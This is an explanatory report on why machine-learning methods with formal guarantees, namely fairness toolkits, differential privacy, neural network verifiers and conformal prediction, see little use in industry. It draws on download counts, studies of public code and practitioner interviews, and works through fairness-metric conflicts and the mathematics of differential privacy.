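# Why machine-learning methods with formal guarantees see little use in industry

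## What a formal guarantee promises and how its use is measured

A machine-learning system is a program that learns its behavior from patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Before release, developers usually test a system by running it on examples with known answers and counting the mistakes. Some methods also come with a formal guarantee, which is a proved statement that the method's output has a specified property whenever specified assumptions hold.

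Four families of such methods have drawn a great deal of research. Fairness toolkits are code libraries that compare a model's outcomes or errors between groups of people and help narrow the gaps. Differential privacy limits how much a published statistic or a trained model can reveal about any one person. Neural network verifiers try to prove that a trained network, the layered kind of model behind most current AI, has some property for every input in a given region. Conformal prediction turns a model's single answers into sets or intervals that contain the true answer at a chosen rate.

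Academic interest in these methods seems to far exceed their use. *A bottom-up approach to making differential privacy ubiquitous* (Desfontaines, 2022) compares about 4,300 papers on differential privacy for 2021 with the six real-world deployments Desfontaines could find. A deployment is use in a product, service or official release that people depend on. Nobody has a complete list of deployments for any of the four families, so the claim that industry makes little use of formal guarantees needs testing. The test depends on what a guarantee covers and what counts as using it.

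### How a guarantee differs from a test

Suppose a bank runs its model on 1,000 past applications and finds no errors. By a statistical rule of thumb, when 1,000 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. This bound holds only if future applications resemble the past ones, and it does not cover an applicant who deliberately searches for an input that makes the model fail.

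A guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 gray image can get one shade lighter, get one shade darker or stay the same, there are 3 to the power of 784 variants, a number with more than 370 digits, so testing them all is impossible. A verifier instead calculates limits on what the network can output. For example, the free library auto_LiRPA can compute a lower and an upper bound on the network's score for each possible answer when every pixel may change by up to a set amount, as in the tutorial on its *Examples* page. If the lower bound for "seven" is above the upper bound for every other digit, no permitted change can alter the answer. If the bounds overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the bounds may just be too loose.

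Any guarantee has four parts: the property that the proof establishes, the assumptions the proof needs, the strength of the guarantee (the confidence with which it holds), and the object it covers. That object may be one model, a whole procedure or an average over many cases.

| Family | Property | Assumptions | Strength or confidence | Object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness toolkits | A chosen error or outcome rate differs between groups by no more than a set gap. | New cases resemble the data behind the calculation. | A smaller permitted gap makes a stronger guarantee. | It covers group averages for one model. |
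| Differential privacy | One unit of data has only a limited effect on the probability of any output. | The software adds the required noise and accounts for every use of the data. | A number called epsilon sets the strength, and smaller is stronger. | It covers the procedure that processes the data. |
| Neural network verification | No input in a given region changes the model's answer. | The verifier makes no false proofs, and the running network matches the one it analyzed. | The proof has no exceptions inside the region, so a larger region makes it stronger. | It covers one trained network around the inputs that somebody checked. |
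| Conformal prediction | The prediction set contains the true answer. | Shuffling past and new data together would not change their probabilities. | The user picks the rate at which this holds, such as 90 percent. | It covers the average over many predictions. |

A guarantee can be true but too weak to be worth much. In differential privacy, an epsilon of 1.7, the value in a code sample by Desfontaines, means that one record can make any given output at most about 5.5 times more or less likely. At an epsilon of 10, the permitted factor is above 22,000. A simple count of differentially private systems would include both despite this difference.

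People misread what a guarantee covers more easily than any other part of it. A 90 percent conformal guarantee means that the prediction sets will contain the true answer for at least 90 percent of patients in the long run, but the rate may be much lower for the group a particular patient belongs to.

Fairness toolkits fit the scheme least well. Much of what they contain is measurement, and a fairness metric computed on one dataset is an ordinary test result. Only the algorithms that force a model to meet a constraint provide a guarantee, and it extends to new people only under the assumption in the table. The introduction to Fairlearn, one of the best-known toolkits, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *fairlearn* page, states that quantitative metrics miss many aspects of fairness, such as justice and due process, and that the many available metrics cannot all be satisfied at once.

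### Levels of use and ways of counting them

Desfontaines, who then worked at Tumult Labs, a startup selling differential privacy software, described the many steps between first interest and a private release. A newcomer installs an open-source library, follows tutorials and runs it on some real data. They must then balance privacy against accuracy, choose parameters, get managers' approval and sort out operations before publishing a private release. In his sketch, which was not based on a survey, almost nobody who starts reaches that point.

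Trying a tool, measuring with it and letting it change a shipped system are different levels of use. A developer who computes a fairness metric has measured something, but the metric affects what ships only if the team retrains the model or holds back the release because of it. An engineer can run a verifier, read that it proved the property for some of the test inputs, and ship the network unchanged. A forecasting team can plot conformal intervals in a notebook while the planning software still uses a single number. Differential privacy has less room for a middle level, since the noise is either added to the published output or left out. The people a guarantee is meant to protect don't benefit until it reaches the shipped system, yet most of the available evidence is about trying and measuring.

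Paper counts are the easiest evidence to collect. They measure what researchers find interesting and can publish, and they can rise for years even if no one deploys the methods.

Lists of published deployments come much closer to measuring actual use, but they include only deployments that organizations have announced. A bank that uses conformal intervals in its fraud model without saying so publicly will not appear. Nearly all the organizations Desfontaines found were large, which he attributed to their ability to pay for specialist teams. That is plausible, but large organizations also write more publicly about their engineering, which may explain part of the pattern.

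Public code shows use in more detail, because a researcher can see which functions a developer called and when. *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (2025), a study of fairness toolkits by Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, started with 1,096 candidate repositories on GitHub and had 20 left after filtering for real applications, so a raw count of repositories can greatly overstate use. This method cannot reach most company code, because it is private.

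Interviews and surveys do collect information from inside companies, but their samples are small, and people who agree to spend an hour talking about fairness or privacy probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Cannavale and colleagues note that such studies also rely mostly on self-reports, which may not match how practitioners use a toolkit or whether they use it at all.

### What library downloads show

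The remaining measure is downloads, which are public but very easy to over-interpret. Most machine-learning code is written in Python, and programmers install Python libraries from a public store, the Python Package Index (PyPI). PyPI itself does not display download counts, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. The counts can be too low or too high. The standard installer keeps copies, so a second installation on the same machine may not be counted. Some organizations keep a mirror, a full copy of the index, from which a thousand employees can install a library while PyPI records one download. Mirrors also download packages that nobody wants. According to PyPI Stats' *FAQs*, one might therefore expect mirrors to hide users of popular packages and inflate the counts of obscure ones.

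A small package called fair-seldonian shows what inflated download counts can look like. pepy.tech's *fair-seldonian* page lists four versions with 552, 512, 511 and 488 downloads. People who install a package normally get the newest version, so such similar counts suggest that automated programs are downloading every version.

Automated installation distorts the large numbers too. Many software teams have servers that rebuild a program from scratch after each change and download every library again. In *PyPI in the face*, Loïc Estève, a developer of scikit-learn, the standard general-purpose machine-learning library for Python, reports that the library had about 100 million downloads a month in 2025, while its website had 1.2 million visitors. On the day he examined, more than half of the downloads went to machines running Amazon Linux, an operating system for rented cloud servers. The most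 downloaded release that year dated from Christmas Day 2021, which is hard to explain if people were choosing which version to install. Only 10 to 15 percent of the downloads were labeled as automated builds, so filtering on the label would not remove the problem. Estève suspects that cloud workflows are the cause, but calls this a wild guess. He considers comparing two packages by their downloads misleading.

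With that warning, here are counts for some of the main libraries. Fairlearn and AIF360, which IBM developed, are fairness toolkits. Opacus trains models with differential privacy. MAPIE and crepes do conformal prediction. The Fairlearn count is from the Ecosyste.ms page already mentioned, and the MAPIE count is from Ecosyste.ms' *mapie* page. Both are compared with the count on Ecosyste.ms' *scikit-learn* page. The Opacus count is newer, from pepy.tech's *opacus* page, and is compared with the one on pepy.tech's *scikit-learn* page. The remaining numbers come from pepy.tech's *crepes* page, Cloudsmith's *aif360* page and the package service depscope.dev.

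| Library | Family | Downloads | Date of the count | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Fairness | 141,604 in a month | About October 2025 | Ecosyste.ms |
| AIF360 | Fairness | 8,384 in a week | About March 2026 | Cloudsmith |
| Opacus | Differential privacy | 100,825 in 30 days | Late October 2026 | pepy.tech |
| MAPIE | Conformal prediction | 97,695 in a month | September 2025 | Ecosyste.ms |
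| crepes | Conformal prediction | 20,682 in 30 days | June 2026 | pepy.tech |
| auto_LiRPA | Verification | 108 in a week | May 2026 | depscope.dev |
| scikit-learn | General purpose | 187,559,298 in a month | Late November 2025 | Ecosyste.ms |
| scikit-learn | General purpose | 187,639,041 in 30 days | Mid-October 2026 | pepy.tech |

Scikit-learn is downloaded roughly 1,300 times for every download of Fairlearn and 1,900 times for every download of MAPIE or Opacus. The specialist libraries are surely minor by comparison, but the ratios mean little. Thousands of other packages install scikit-learn automatically, including Fairlearn and MAPIE, so a new installation of either can add to scikit-learn's count. Much machine learning also raises no question of fairness or privacy. A better comparison would be with the number of projects that had a use for the guarantee, but nobody has counted those.

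auto_LiRPA's PyPI download count is a nearly worthless measure of its use, because the instructions on its *Installation* page have users copy the code from GitHub, and PyPI doesn't count those installations. The count is about 460 a month, fewer than the 744 in 30 days for fair-seldonian.

Download trends are no more reliable as a measure of use. MAPIE had 50,766 monthly downloads in May 2024, according to an earlier copy of Ecosyste.ms' *mapie* page, so its count nearly doubled in 16 months, growing about 4.2 percent a month. Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne, in *Data deep dive #1* (2026), found that downloads of 40 popular Python data libraries grew by an average of around 2.4 percent a month in the 16 months before the AI coding agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025, and over 5.4 percent a month in the 16 months after. They suspect that coding agents are behind much of the rise, but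 call it a correlation. MAPIE's growth rate is between the two averages, about what would be expected of a library with no special surge of interest.

On the same pages, Ecosyste.ms lists 145 public repositories that depend on the Python version of Fairlearn but only 6 that depend on MAPIE, although their downloads are of the same order. Yet MAPIE has clear links to industry. The consultancy Capgemini Invent and the tire maker Michelin helped develop it, and its contributors' e-mail addresses include some from the French railway SNCF and the delivery company Delivery Hero, so somebody at these firms has at least tried it. For Opacus, by contrast, downloads may overstate industrial use. Facebook AI's *Introducing Opacus* (2020) presented the library as useful for research as well as engineering, and some unknown share of its downloads must be for writing papers.

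### Four candidate explanations

Where use is low, four explanations are possible: the guarantee does not match what users need, it reduces accuracy too much or needs too much computing power, it is too hard to apply, or nobody is rewarded for using it. These explanations overlap in practice, so the most useful evidence comes from cases in which one of these conditions changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

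If a method sees little use because its guarantee doesn't match what users need, some people who could easily use it should still decline. It would be strong evidence for this explanation if a team with money and expertise understood the theorem but rejected the method because the proved property is not the one that worries them. It would also be strong evidence if a team took measurements with a toolkit and then made its decision some other way. It would be evidence against the explanation if many people adopted the method as soon as it became cheaper or simpler, with the same guarantee.

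Utility cost, meaning the accuracy, usefulness or computing power given up to obtain the guarantee, makes a sharper prediction. Use should follow the cost. Differential privacy should do well on huge datasets, where the noise disappears among millions of records, and badly on small ones, and teams should report giving up after they saw the accuracy figures. A cheap method that still goes unused would be awkward for this view. Conformal prediction is the obvious case to look at, because a library like MAPIE works with a model that already exists and mainly needs some extra data to set the width of the intervals. (Intervals too wide to act on would be a cost as well.)

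If difficulty of use is the obstacle, some people who want the guarantee should give up while trying to get it. Desfontaines listed hurdles he had heard about: documentation that seems written for experts, unfamiliar settings such as limits on how large each value may be, first results that are almost pure noise, and no way to predict how accurate the output will be. He said he did not know for sure why people gave up, and his employer was selling an easier tool, so his list still needs to be checked. Noisy first results also make it hard to distinguish difficulty of use from a loss of accuracy that privacy makes unavoidable. A user who sees them will blame privacy, whereas Desfontaines blamed a badly chosen strategy for producing the statistics. Having an expert help the user is one way to test this. If the accuracy recovers, the problem was difficulty, and if it stays poor, the loss comes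 from privacy itself. It would be evidence against difficulty if people readily installed simple, well-documented tools but never used them in a product.

Weak incentives are a likely cause of low use when the organization that pays for a guarantee is not the one that benefits. If they are the cause, adoption should follow laws, contracts and demanding customers, and organizations should put up with high costs and clumsy tools once they have to. Widespread voluntary adoption would be evidence against this explanation, and so would continued neglect under a rule that requires the guarantee. Desfontaines's evidence is mixed. Most of the public deployments he knew of began with engineers who built a prototype and argued for it internally, without any order from above. But they still needed approval from a manager, who could stop the project if he or she had no reason to care. He also warned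 that people who adopt privacy technology for compliance often do the bare minimum. With differential privacy, that could mean choosing an epsilon so large that it protects hardly anyone, so a jump in deployments after a new law would count as a success only if their parameters gave meaningful protection.

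## Fairness toolkits and how developers use them

Fairness toolkits are the easiest of the four families to try. A developer installs a free Python library, gives it a model's predictions and each person's group, and within minutes gets a measure of the gap between groups. Changing the model to reduce that gap takes more work, and proving that the gap will stay small for new people is harder still. Public code suggests that few developers do more than measure the gap.

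### What the toolkits contain

IBM's AIF360 is the largest of the well-known toolkits. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) reported that it had more than 71 fairness metrics and nine mitigation algorithms. IBM recommends it only for allocation or risk assessment problems with clearly defined protected groups. Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research, and a community of contributors now maintains it. It has fewer methods than AIF360, and its commands resemble those of scikit-learn. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, is mainly an auditing tool that turns a model's predictions into reports and charts of group differences.

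Developers can mitigate bias before, during or after training. Suppose a lender has records of two equally large groups of past borrowers, and 50 percent of group A repaid but only 20 percent of group B. Reweighing, a method in AIF360, changes how much each record counts in training. A record's weight is the share of records that would have its group and repayment outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Borrowers who repaid get a weight of 0.7 in group A and 1.75 in group B, while those who defaulted get 1.3 and about 0.81. The weighted repayment rate is then 35 percent in both groups, so the model is less likely to use group membership to predict repayment.

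Methods that work during training add a penalty or a constraint to the quantity that training minimizes. Methods that work after training change only the model's outputs, for example by setting a different approval threshold for each group, so they are convenient when a company has bought the model from someone else. But *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) points out that using different thresholds amounts to direct discrimination.

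Most of the metrics compare rates between groups. Demographic parity holds when the model approves the same share of each group, regardless of how many in each would repay. If Ŷ = 1 stands for approval and A for the group, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) must be the same for every group a. Equalized odds also uses the true outcome, Y, which is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for those who would default. Among people who would repay, the model must approve the same share of each group (the true-positive rate), and the same must hold among those who would default (the false-positive rate). In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) must not depend on a for either value of y.

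### Which functions carry a theorem

Most mitigation functions, like the metrics, offer no guarantees about future applicants. Reweighing balances the training data exactly, but it sets no limit on the gap between groups in the trained model's approvals. Other methods have a parameter that the developer sets by trial and error. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces code from a credit-scoring project that tries eight settings, from 1 to 150, for a penalty from AIF360.

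The main exception is the reductions method, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018 in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Both AIF360 and Fairlearn include it. The developer sets a limit, for example that no group's approval rate may differ from the overall rate by more than 2 percentage points. The program then works in rounds:

1. It trains a model in the ordinary way, for accuracy alone.
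2. It measures each group's approval rate on the training data and compares the gaps with the limit.
3. It raises a penalty for every limit that the model broke, and raises it further for larger violations.
4. It turns the penalties into costs for individual records. If the model approved too many people in group A, approving anyone in that group now costs more, and approving anyone in group B costs less.
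5. It trains a new model with these costs and goes back to step 2.

The final model is a mixture of the models from all the rounds, and the program picks one of them at random for each applicant. Training lowers the expression err(Q) + Σ λₖ(vₖ(Q) − ε), the penalty updates raise it, and the rounds approach a point where the two balance. Here Q is the mixture, err(Q) is its error rate, vₖ(Q) is the gap that limit k restricts, ε is the permitted gap and λₖ is the penalty.

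Agarwal and colleagues proved bounds on the mixture's error and fairness gaps. Let B be a cap on the total penalty, and let ν be the distance from the balance point at which the program stops. The mixture's training error is at most 2ν above that of the best mixture that respects the limits, and no gap exceeds its limit by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. With B at 100 and ν at 0.01, the extra error is at most 2 percentage points and the extra gap is at most about 1 point. Another theorem extends these bounds to people outside the training data, with a margin that shrinks as the data grow and depends heavily on the size of the smallest group.

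The proof assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the old ones and that every retraining finds the best available model, which ordinary training software can't guarantee. The random choice is also awkward, since a lender would have to explain why two identical applicants got different answers.

*Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Thomas et al., 2019) describes "Seldonian" algorithms, which let the user write a rule as a function g that is zero or less when a model obeys it. The probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the rule must be at most δ, which the user also chooses. The algorithm sets part of the data aside, uses the rest to choose a promising model, and then uses the reserved part to calculate an upper confidence limit on g for that model. If the limit is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of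 a model.

This safety test can require a lot of data. Suppose approval rates may differ by at most 5 points, with 95 percent confidence, and the reserved data include 1,000 people from each group. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of yes-or-no answers, gives a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference. A model with no measured gap would therefore fail, and passing would take nearly 1,500 people from each group. A Student's t-test would reduce the margin to about 4.4 points, so the same model would pass, but the t-test's confidence level is only approximate.

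A developer who uses only the popular libraries is unlikely to come across a Seldonian algorithm. Das and colleagues list 24 mitigation methods in the 13 Python fairness libraries they studied, and none is Seldonian.

### What public code shows

In March 2025, Cannavale and colleagues searched for Python code that imports any of seven fairness toolkits. Nearly half of the 1,096 candidate repositories were academic, with 275 reproducing experiments from research papers and 258 holding course material, tutorials and similar material. Another 115 were fairness tools themselves. Only 31, or 2.8 percent, were applied projects, in which somebody was building a particular model for a practical purpose. The researchers then removed copies and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation or sample code, which left 20.

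The final versions of these 20 projects contained 106 calls to toolkit functions, of which 99 measured bias and 7 corrected it. Two modules, the metrics in Fairlearn and one set of metrics in AIF360, accounted for 77 of the calls. Counting calls somewhat overstates the imbalance, because a careful developer might compute a dozen metrics before and after a single correction. Counting projects is fairer, and only 4 of the 20 used the toolkits to correct bias.

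Project histories show that developers typically added metric calls early, kept them for a median of about 620 days, and hardly ever changed them. They added mitigation calls one to two years later and kept them for a median of about 140 days. Cannavale and colleagues conclude that developers set up fairness measurement once and then forget it, while they try mitigation only briefly.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. There were only a handful of mitigation calls to time. A call that nobody removed counts as lasting until the end of the project's record, so a call added late gets a shorter lifespan even if the developers were happy with it. The 620 days are also hard to reconcile with the projects' lengths. By the first and last dates that Cannavale and colleagues list, only two of the 20 projects ran for at least 600 days. Those two must have supplied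 about half of the measurements, unless the count continued after other projects had stopped.

It is also unclear how many of the 20 were real applications. One, KServe, is a widely used platform for running models, with more than 4,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). None of the other 19 has more than two stars. Two have the university course code IE7374 in their names. Those two and six others all began in autumn 2024 and ended between December 9 and 17, which looks very much like the end of a semester. If all eight are coursework, the search found at most 12 applied projects outside the classroom.

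Such a search can't reach company code, which could differ in either direction. A bank, unlike a student, has lawyers and customers who may insist that somebody act on a bad metric, but it may also have nobody who looks at the metric. The search would also miss teams that calculate the gap in their own code or respond to a bad metric by collecting more data, since neither requires a toolkit function.

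Das and colleagues ran a similar search in the same month with 13 libraries and got a somewhat more favorable picture. They kept 204 repositories that called a fairness function. About 71 percent were for learning or exploration, and 60 addressed what the researchers considered real-world problems, most often credit approval and model monitoring. The reported percentages imply that at least 22 of the 60, or over a third, used some form of mitigation, compared with a fifth in the smaller sample.

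Das and colleagues used looser criteria, however. One of their examples, on police use of force, comes from a repository named CE888-7-SP, which also looks like a course code. Another calls a fairness library only to convert a file of comments into a different format, which they note has no effect on fairness. Of the 60 real-world repositories, 50 used only general-purpose counts, such as the number of false positives, and 10 used a metric that compares groups directly. None checked smaller subgroups, such as older women, or tested whether the model treats similar individuals alike. The number of repositories grew over the years, but so did machine learning as a whole, and they acknowledge that the share concerned with fairness may not have risen.

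### Why developers measure and stop there

A study of people using the toolkits explains part of this pattern. Deng and colleagues recruited 11 practitioners who had met fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Each built a model to predict which Portuguese secondary school students needed extra tutoring, then spent about an hour exploring Fairlearn and AIF360 while thinking aloud. The researchers also ran an anonymous survey, and 56 people completed at least one section.

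Ten of the 11 participants said that their workplace would adopt a toolkit only if it fitted easily into their existing process. Eight noticed that Fairlearn works much like scikit-learn, which they already used. The toolkits' poor fit with the task was a bigger obstacle. Seven participants had started by predicting a number, such as a grade, but both toolkits supported yes-or-no predictions better, so five of the seven changed the problem to suit the software. In a real project, this would also have changed the question being answered for the school.

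Most participants also copied example code without adapting it, and only one thought through what a particular metric would mean for the students. They blamed deadlines, and 14 of 24 survey respondents agreed they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem at work. Participants were trying to finish the study within an hour, which surely encouraged shortcuts, but they said they would do the same in their jobs.

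Sometimes developers can't run a toolkit because their data don't record which group each person belongs to. Every group metric needs this information, and the reductions method needs it during training. One participant noted that datasets in Sweden rarely record race, and US lenders generally may not ask for it outside mortgages. Other developers have the information but delete it. Nine of the 11 participants considered sex a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by deleting sensitive columns. None of the seven checked whether other columns, such as a parent's job, could stand in for the deleted ones.

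Developers outside such a study have similar complaints. de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people on four AI projects at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The interviewees mostly improvised their fairness testing, and they lacked time, suitable data and specialized tools. AIF360 had been free for about six years by then, so the existence of a tool was clearly not enough. This may be partly because the projects included a sign language translator and a facial recognition system, and AIF360's metrics suit loan decisions much better than they suit either of those. Nguyen (2024), in *From Literature to Practice*, evaluated fairness testing tools and found most of them hard to use, poorly documented and difficult to configure.

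In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed 181 software practitioners about their use of fairness toolkits and what might influence it. The strongest predictor of intending to use a toolkit was the belief that it would help with the job, and the strongest predictor of actual use was habit. Neither ease of use nor employer support had a statistically significant effect. If these results hold, simpler tools and more employer support would do little to increase use.

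This survey deserves less weight than the interviews, partly because the researchers favored people who already knew the toolkits well. Anyone who had given up in frustration was less likely to be in the sample. The finding that habit predicts use is also nearly circular, since having a habit of using a tool means using it. The result on expected benefit is more informative. It is consistent with developers skipping mitigation because they doubt it will help them, and Cannavale and colleagues suggest a loss of accuracy as one possible reason. None of these studies recorded how much accuracy a team lost before it gave up on a correction, so they provide only weak evidence that lost accuracy deters developers.

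Whether developers work on fairness seems to depend partly on whether other people ask for it and support it. In a survey by Deng and colleagues, 22 of 24 respondents said stakeholder demand matters when they decide whether to test for fairness. Several of the 30 practitioners interviewed by Balayn and colleagues said their attention to harm depended on whether their employer gave them time or money for it.

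### Choosing between metrics that conflict

Balayn and colleagues also observed developers who had a toolkit and the time to use it. Ten of their participants, who had no practical experience with fairness methods, worked on a model to predict hospital readmissions, took a short tutorial on a toolkit, and then worked on a similar medical problem. They hardly mentioned fairness before the tutorial, but afterward they discussed gaps between groups and the trade-off with accuracy.

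But 12 of the 30 practitioners, including 6 of the 10 newcomers, calculated every metric in the toolkit without considering what each one meant, and declared the model acceptable when a few numbers, often arbitrarily chosen, looked good. One participant said that fairness for many companies "is just a small checkbox". Only a fifth of the participants mentioned that a model's behavior can change when the population changes, although every fairness theorem in these toolkits assumes that the population stays the same.

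Fairness metrics can contradict one another, so calculating all of them doesn't settle whether a model is fair. Suppose the lender's model satisfies equalized odds perfectly, so that in both groups it approves 80 percent of applicants who would repay and 20 percent of those who would default.

| Per 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 40 | 16 |
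| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 10 | 16 |
| All approvals | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay (precision) | 80% | 50% |

Approvals are right four times out of five in group A but about half the time in group B. The model also fails demographic parity, approving 50 percent of one group and 32 percent of the other.

Engineering can't remove the conflict. If p is the share of a group that would repay, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then precision is tp / (tp + f(1 − p)). When t and f are the same in both groups, only p can vary, so precision must differ whenever the repayment rates do, unless the model never approves a defaulter or never approves anyone who would repay. The difference in approval rates is (t − f) times the difference in repayment rates, here 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. It disappears only if t equals f,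 in which case the model can't tell borrowers who would repay from those who wouldn't.

The lender could raise precision in group B to 80 percent by approving only 5 percent of that group's defaulters. This would violate equalized odds, because a defaulter in group A would then be four times as likely to get a loan as one in group B.

The same conflict caused a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

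A better toolkit would not solve this problem, because it comes from a policy decision rather than a flaw in the software. Someone has to decide whether a lender owes more to creditworthy applicants it might wrongly reject or to borrowers it might load with debts they can't repay. A library can show the effects of each choice, but it can't determine which one is right.

In practice, though, whoever is writing the code often makes the decision, and may copy it from the example in the manual. Developers know they need help with it. About a fifth of the 4,212 posts that Das and colleagues collected from the libraries' discussion pages asked for opinions, including on which metric to use. Another interview study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), covered 26 practitioners in 23 countries and reports that developers and other stakeholders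 need to agree on definitions, metrics and a formal process. Few organizations seem to have such a process. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, five of the 31 people who answered the question said their organization had a defined process for dealing with fairness.

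## Differential privacy in published statistics and product data

According to *A bottom-up approach to making differential privacy ubiquitous*, computer scientists broadly agree that differential privacy is the right formal limit on what published data reveal about individuals. By contrast, a developer who wants a fair model has to choose between contradictory definitions. Organizations that use differential privacy still have to choose how strict the limit should be, and they have made very different choices.

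### What the definition limits

Leaving out names does not keep data private. Suppose a company with 40 employees publishes its average salary, $50,000. A month later one person has joined, nobody else's pay has changed, and the company publishes a new average of $51,000. Total pay has risen from $2,000,000 to $2,091,000, so the newcomer earns $91,000.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, blocks this kind of subtraction by making the published number partly random. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit of data, such as one person's record. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

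Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. When δ is zero, including Alice's record can make any output at most e^ε times more or less likely. If ε is small, a reader of the output can hardly tell whether Alice was in the data. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for outputs that break this limit. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) gives a common rule of thumb that keeps δ below 1/n² for n records, which is one in a trillion for a million people. Many real systems allow a larger δ, commonly one in 100,000.

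The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever else someone reading the results knows and however much computing power they have, but it doesn't hide facts about groups. If a study finds that smokers die younger, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not that person took part.

### From one noisy count to a budget

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of patients with a rare disease, and the true number is 100. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism, the simplest way to make the count private, adds a random number x with a probability density proportional to exp(−ε|x|). This noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. When ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the noise changes the count by less than 3 in 95 percent of cases.

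This satisfies the definition. If the hospital publishes 103 and the true count was 100, the noise was 3, which has a density proportional to e⁻³. If one more patient had the disease, the true count was 101 and the noise was 2, which has a density proportional to e⁻². The ratio of these densities is e, about 2.7. No published number can give a larger ratio, because its distances from 100 and 101 differ by at most 1.

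The noise is the same size however many patients are counted. An error of 3 hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it makes a count of 4 useless. A stronger guarantee makes the counts less accurate, and at an ε of 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 14.

Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the hospital answers the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the average of the answers has a standard deviation of only 0.14, and anyone can round it to the true count. The epsilons of successive answers add up, so a hundred answers at an ε of 1 have a total ε of 100. To stay within a total of 1, the hospital could give each answer an ε of 0.01, but then the noise in each answer would have a standard deviation of 141. The epsilons don't add up for counts of separate groups. If each patient lives in one county, a full table of counts by county has the same total ε as a single count.

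Many large releases use a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which measures privacy loss with a different number, ρ. These losses also add up, and a total of ρ guarantees an ε of at most ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). When ρ is small, ε therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so each answer needs less noise.

Small privacy losses per query can still add up to a large total. Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* describes a LinkedIn service that lets marketers query data on the users who engage with their content. Each answer has an ε of 0.15, but the cap on queries allows each analyst a total ε of 34.9 per month.

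### Noise at the center or on the device

In central differential privacy, a hospital that knows the true count of patients adds noise before publishing it. This protects patients from readers of the statistic, but not from the hospital or anyone who breaks into its files. In local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise to their answers before sending them, so the organization never receives the true answers.

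The oldest local method is randomized response. Each phone secretly flips a coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it flips again to choose between "yes" and "no". A phone whose true answer is "yes" reports "yes" 75 percent of the time, and one whose true answer is "no" reports "yes" 25 percent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The company can still estimate the total because it knows how often the coins produce false answers.

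Local noise reduces accuracy far more than central noise does. With a million users, the estimated number of true "yes" answers has a standard deviation of about 870, compared with about 1.3 for a central count with the same ε. That error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a company with a huge user base can tolerate it. With 1,000 users, the error would be nearly 3 percentage points. This largely explains why local deployments come from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft rather than from small clinics.

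Hybrid designs reduce the penalty. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, finds new words for its dictionary by collecting noisy reports, with a local ε of 10, from phones. According to Desfontaines, this corresponds to a central ε of about 0.32.

### A few organizations and a great many people

The comparison of about 4,300 papers with six deployments seems to be about a single year's activity. Its graph of deployments has one point in 2008 and then nothing until 2016, so the six were probably new in 2021. The total is larger. Khavkin and Toch reviewed 140 articles, of which 42 described deployments, 32 by companies and 10 by governments or non-profits. (Their abstract attaches the figure of 140 to the deployments, but most of the articles were academic research.)

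A public registry now collects such cases. Dwork and two colleagues proposed one in 2019, and *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) announced its launch in September 2025. The research prototype listed 21 deployments, and the live version listed over 30 by December 15, 2025 (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed hosting the registry, and *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (Howarth, 2026) gives a planned date of around August 2026.

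All these counts miss unannounced deployments. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) reports that the 16 practitioners who tried the prototype saw reasons not to publish, including the effort and the risk of making their choices public. Desfontaines also has a second list of projects that don't publish complete settings, including usage analytics in the Brave browser and the Google Maps feature that shows how busy a place is.

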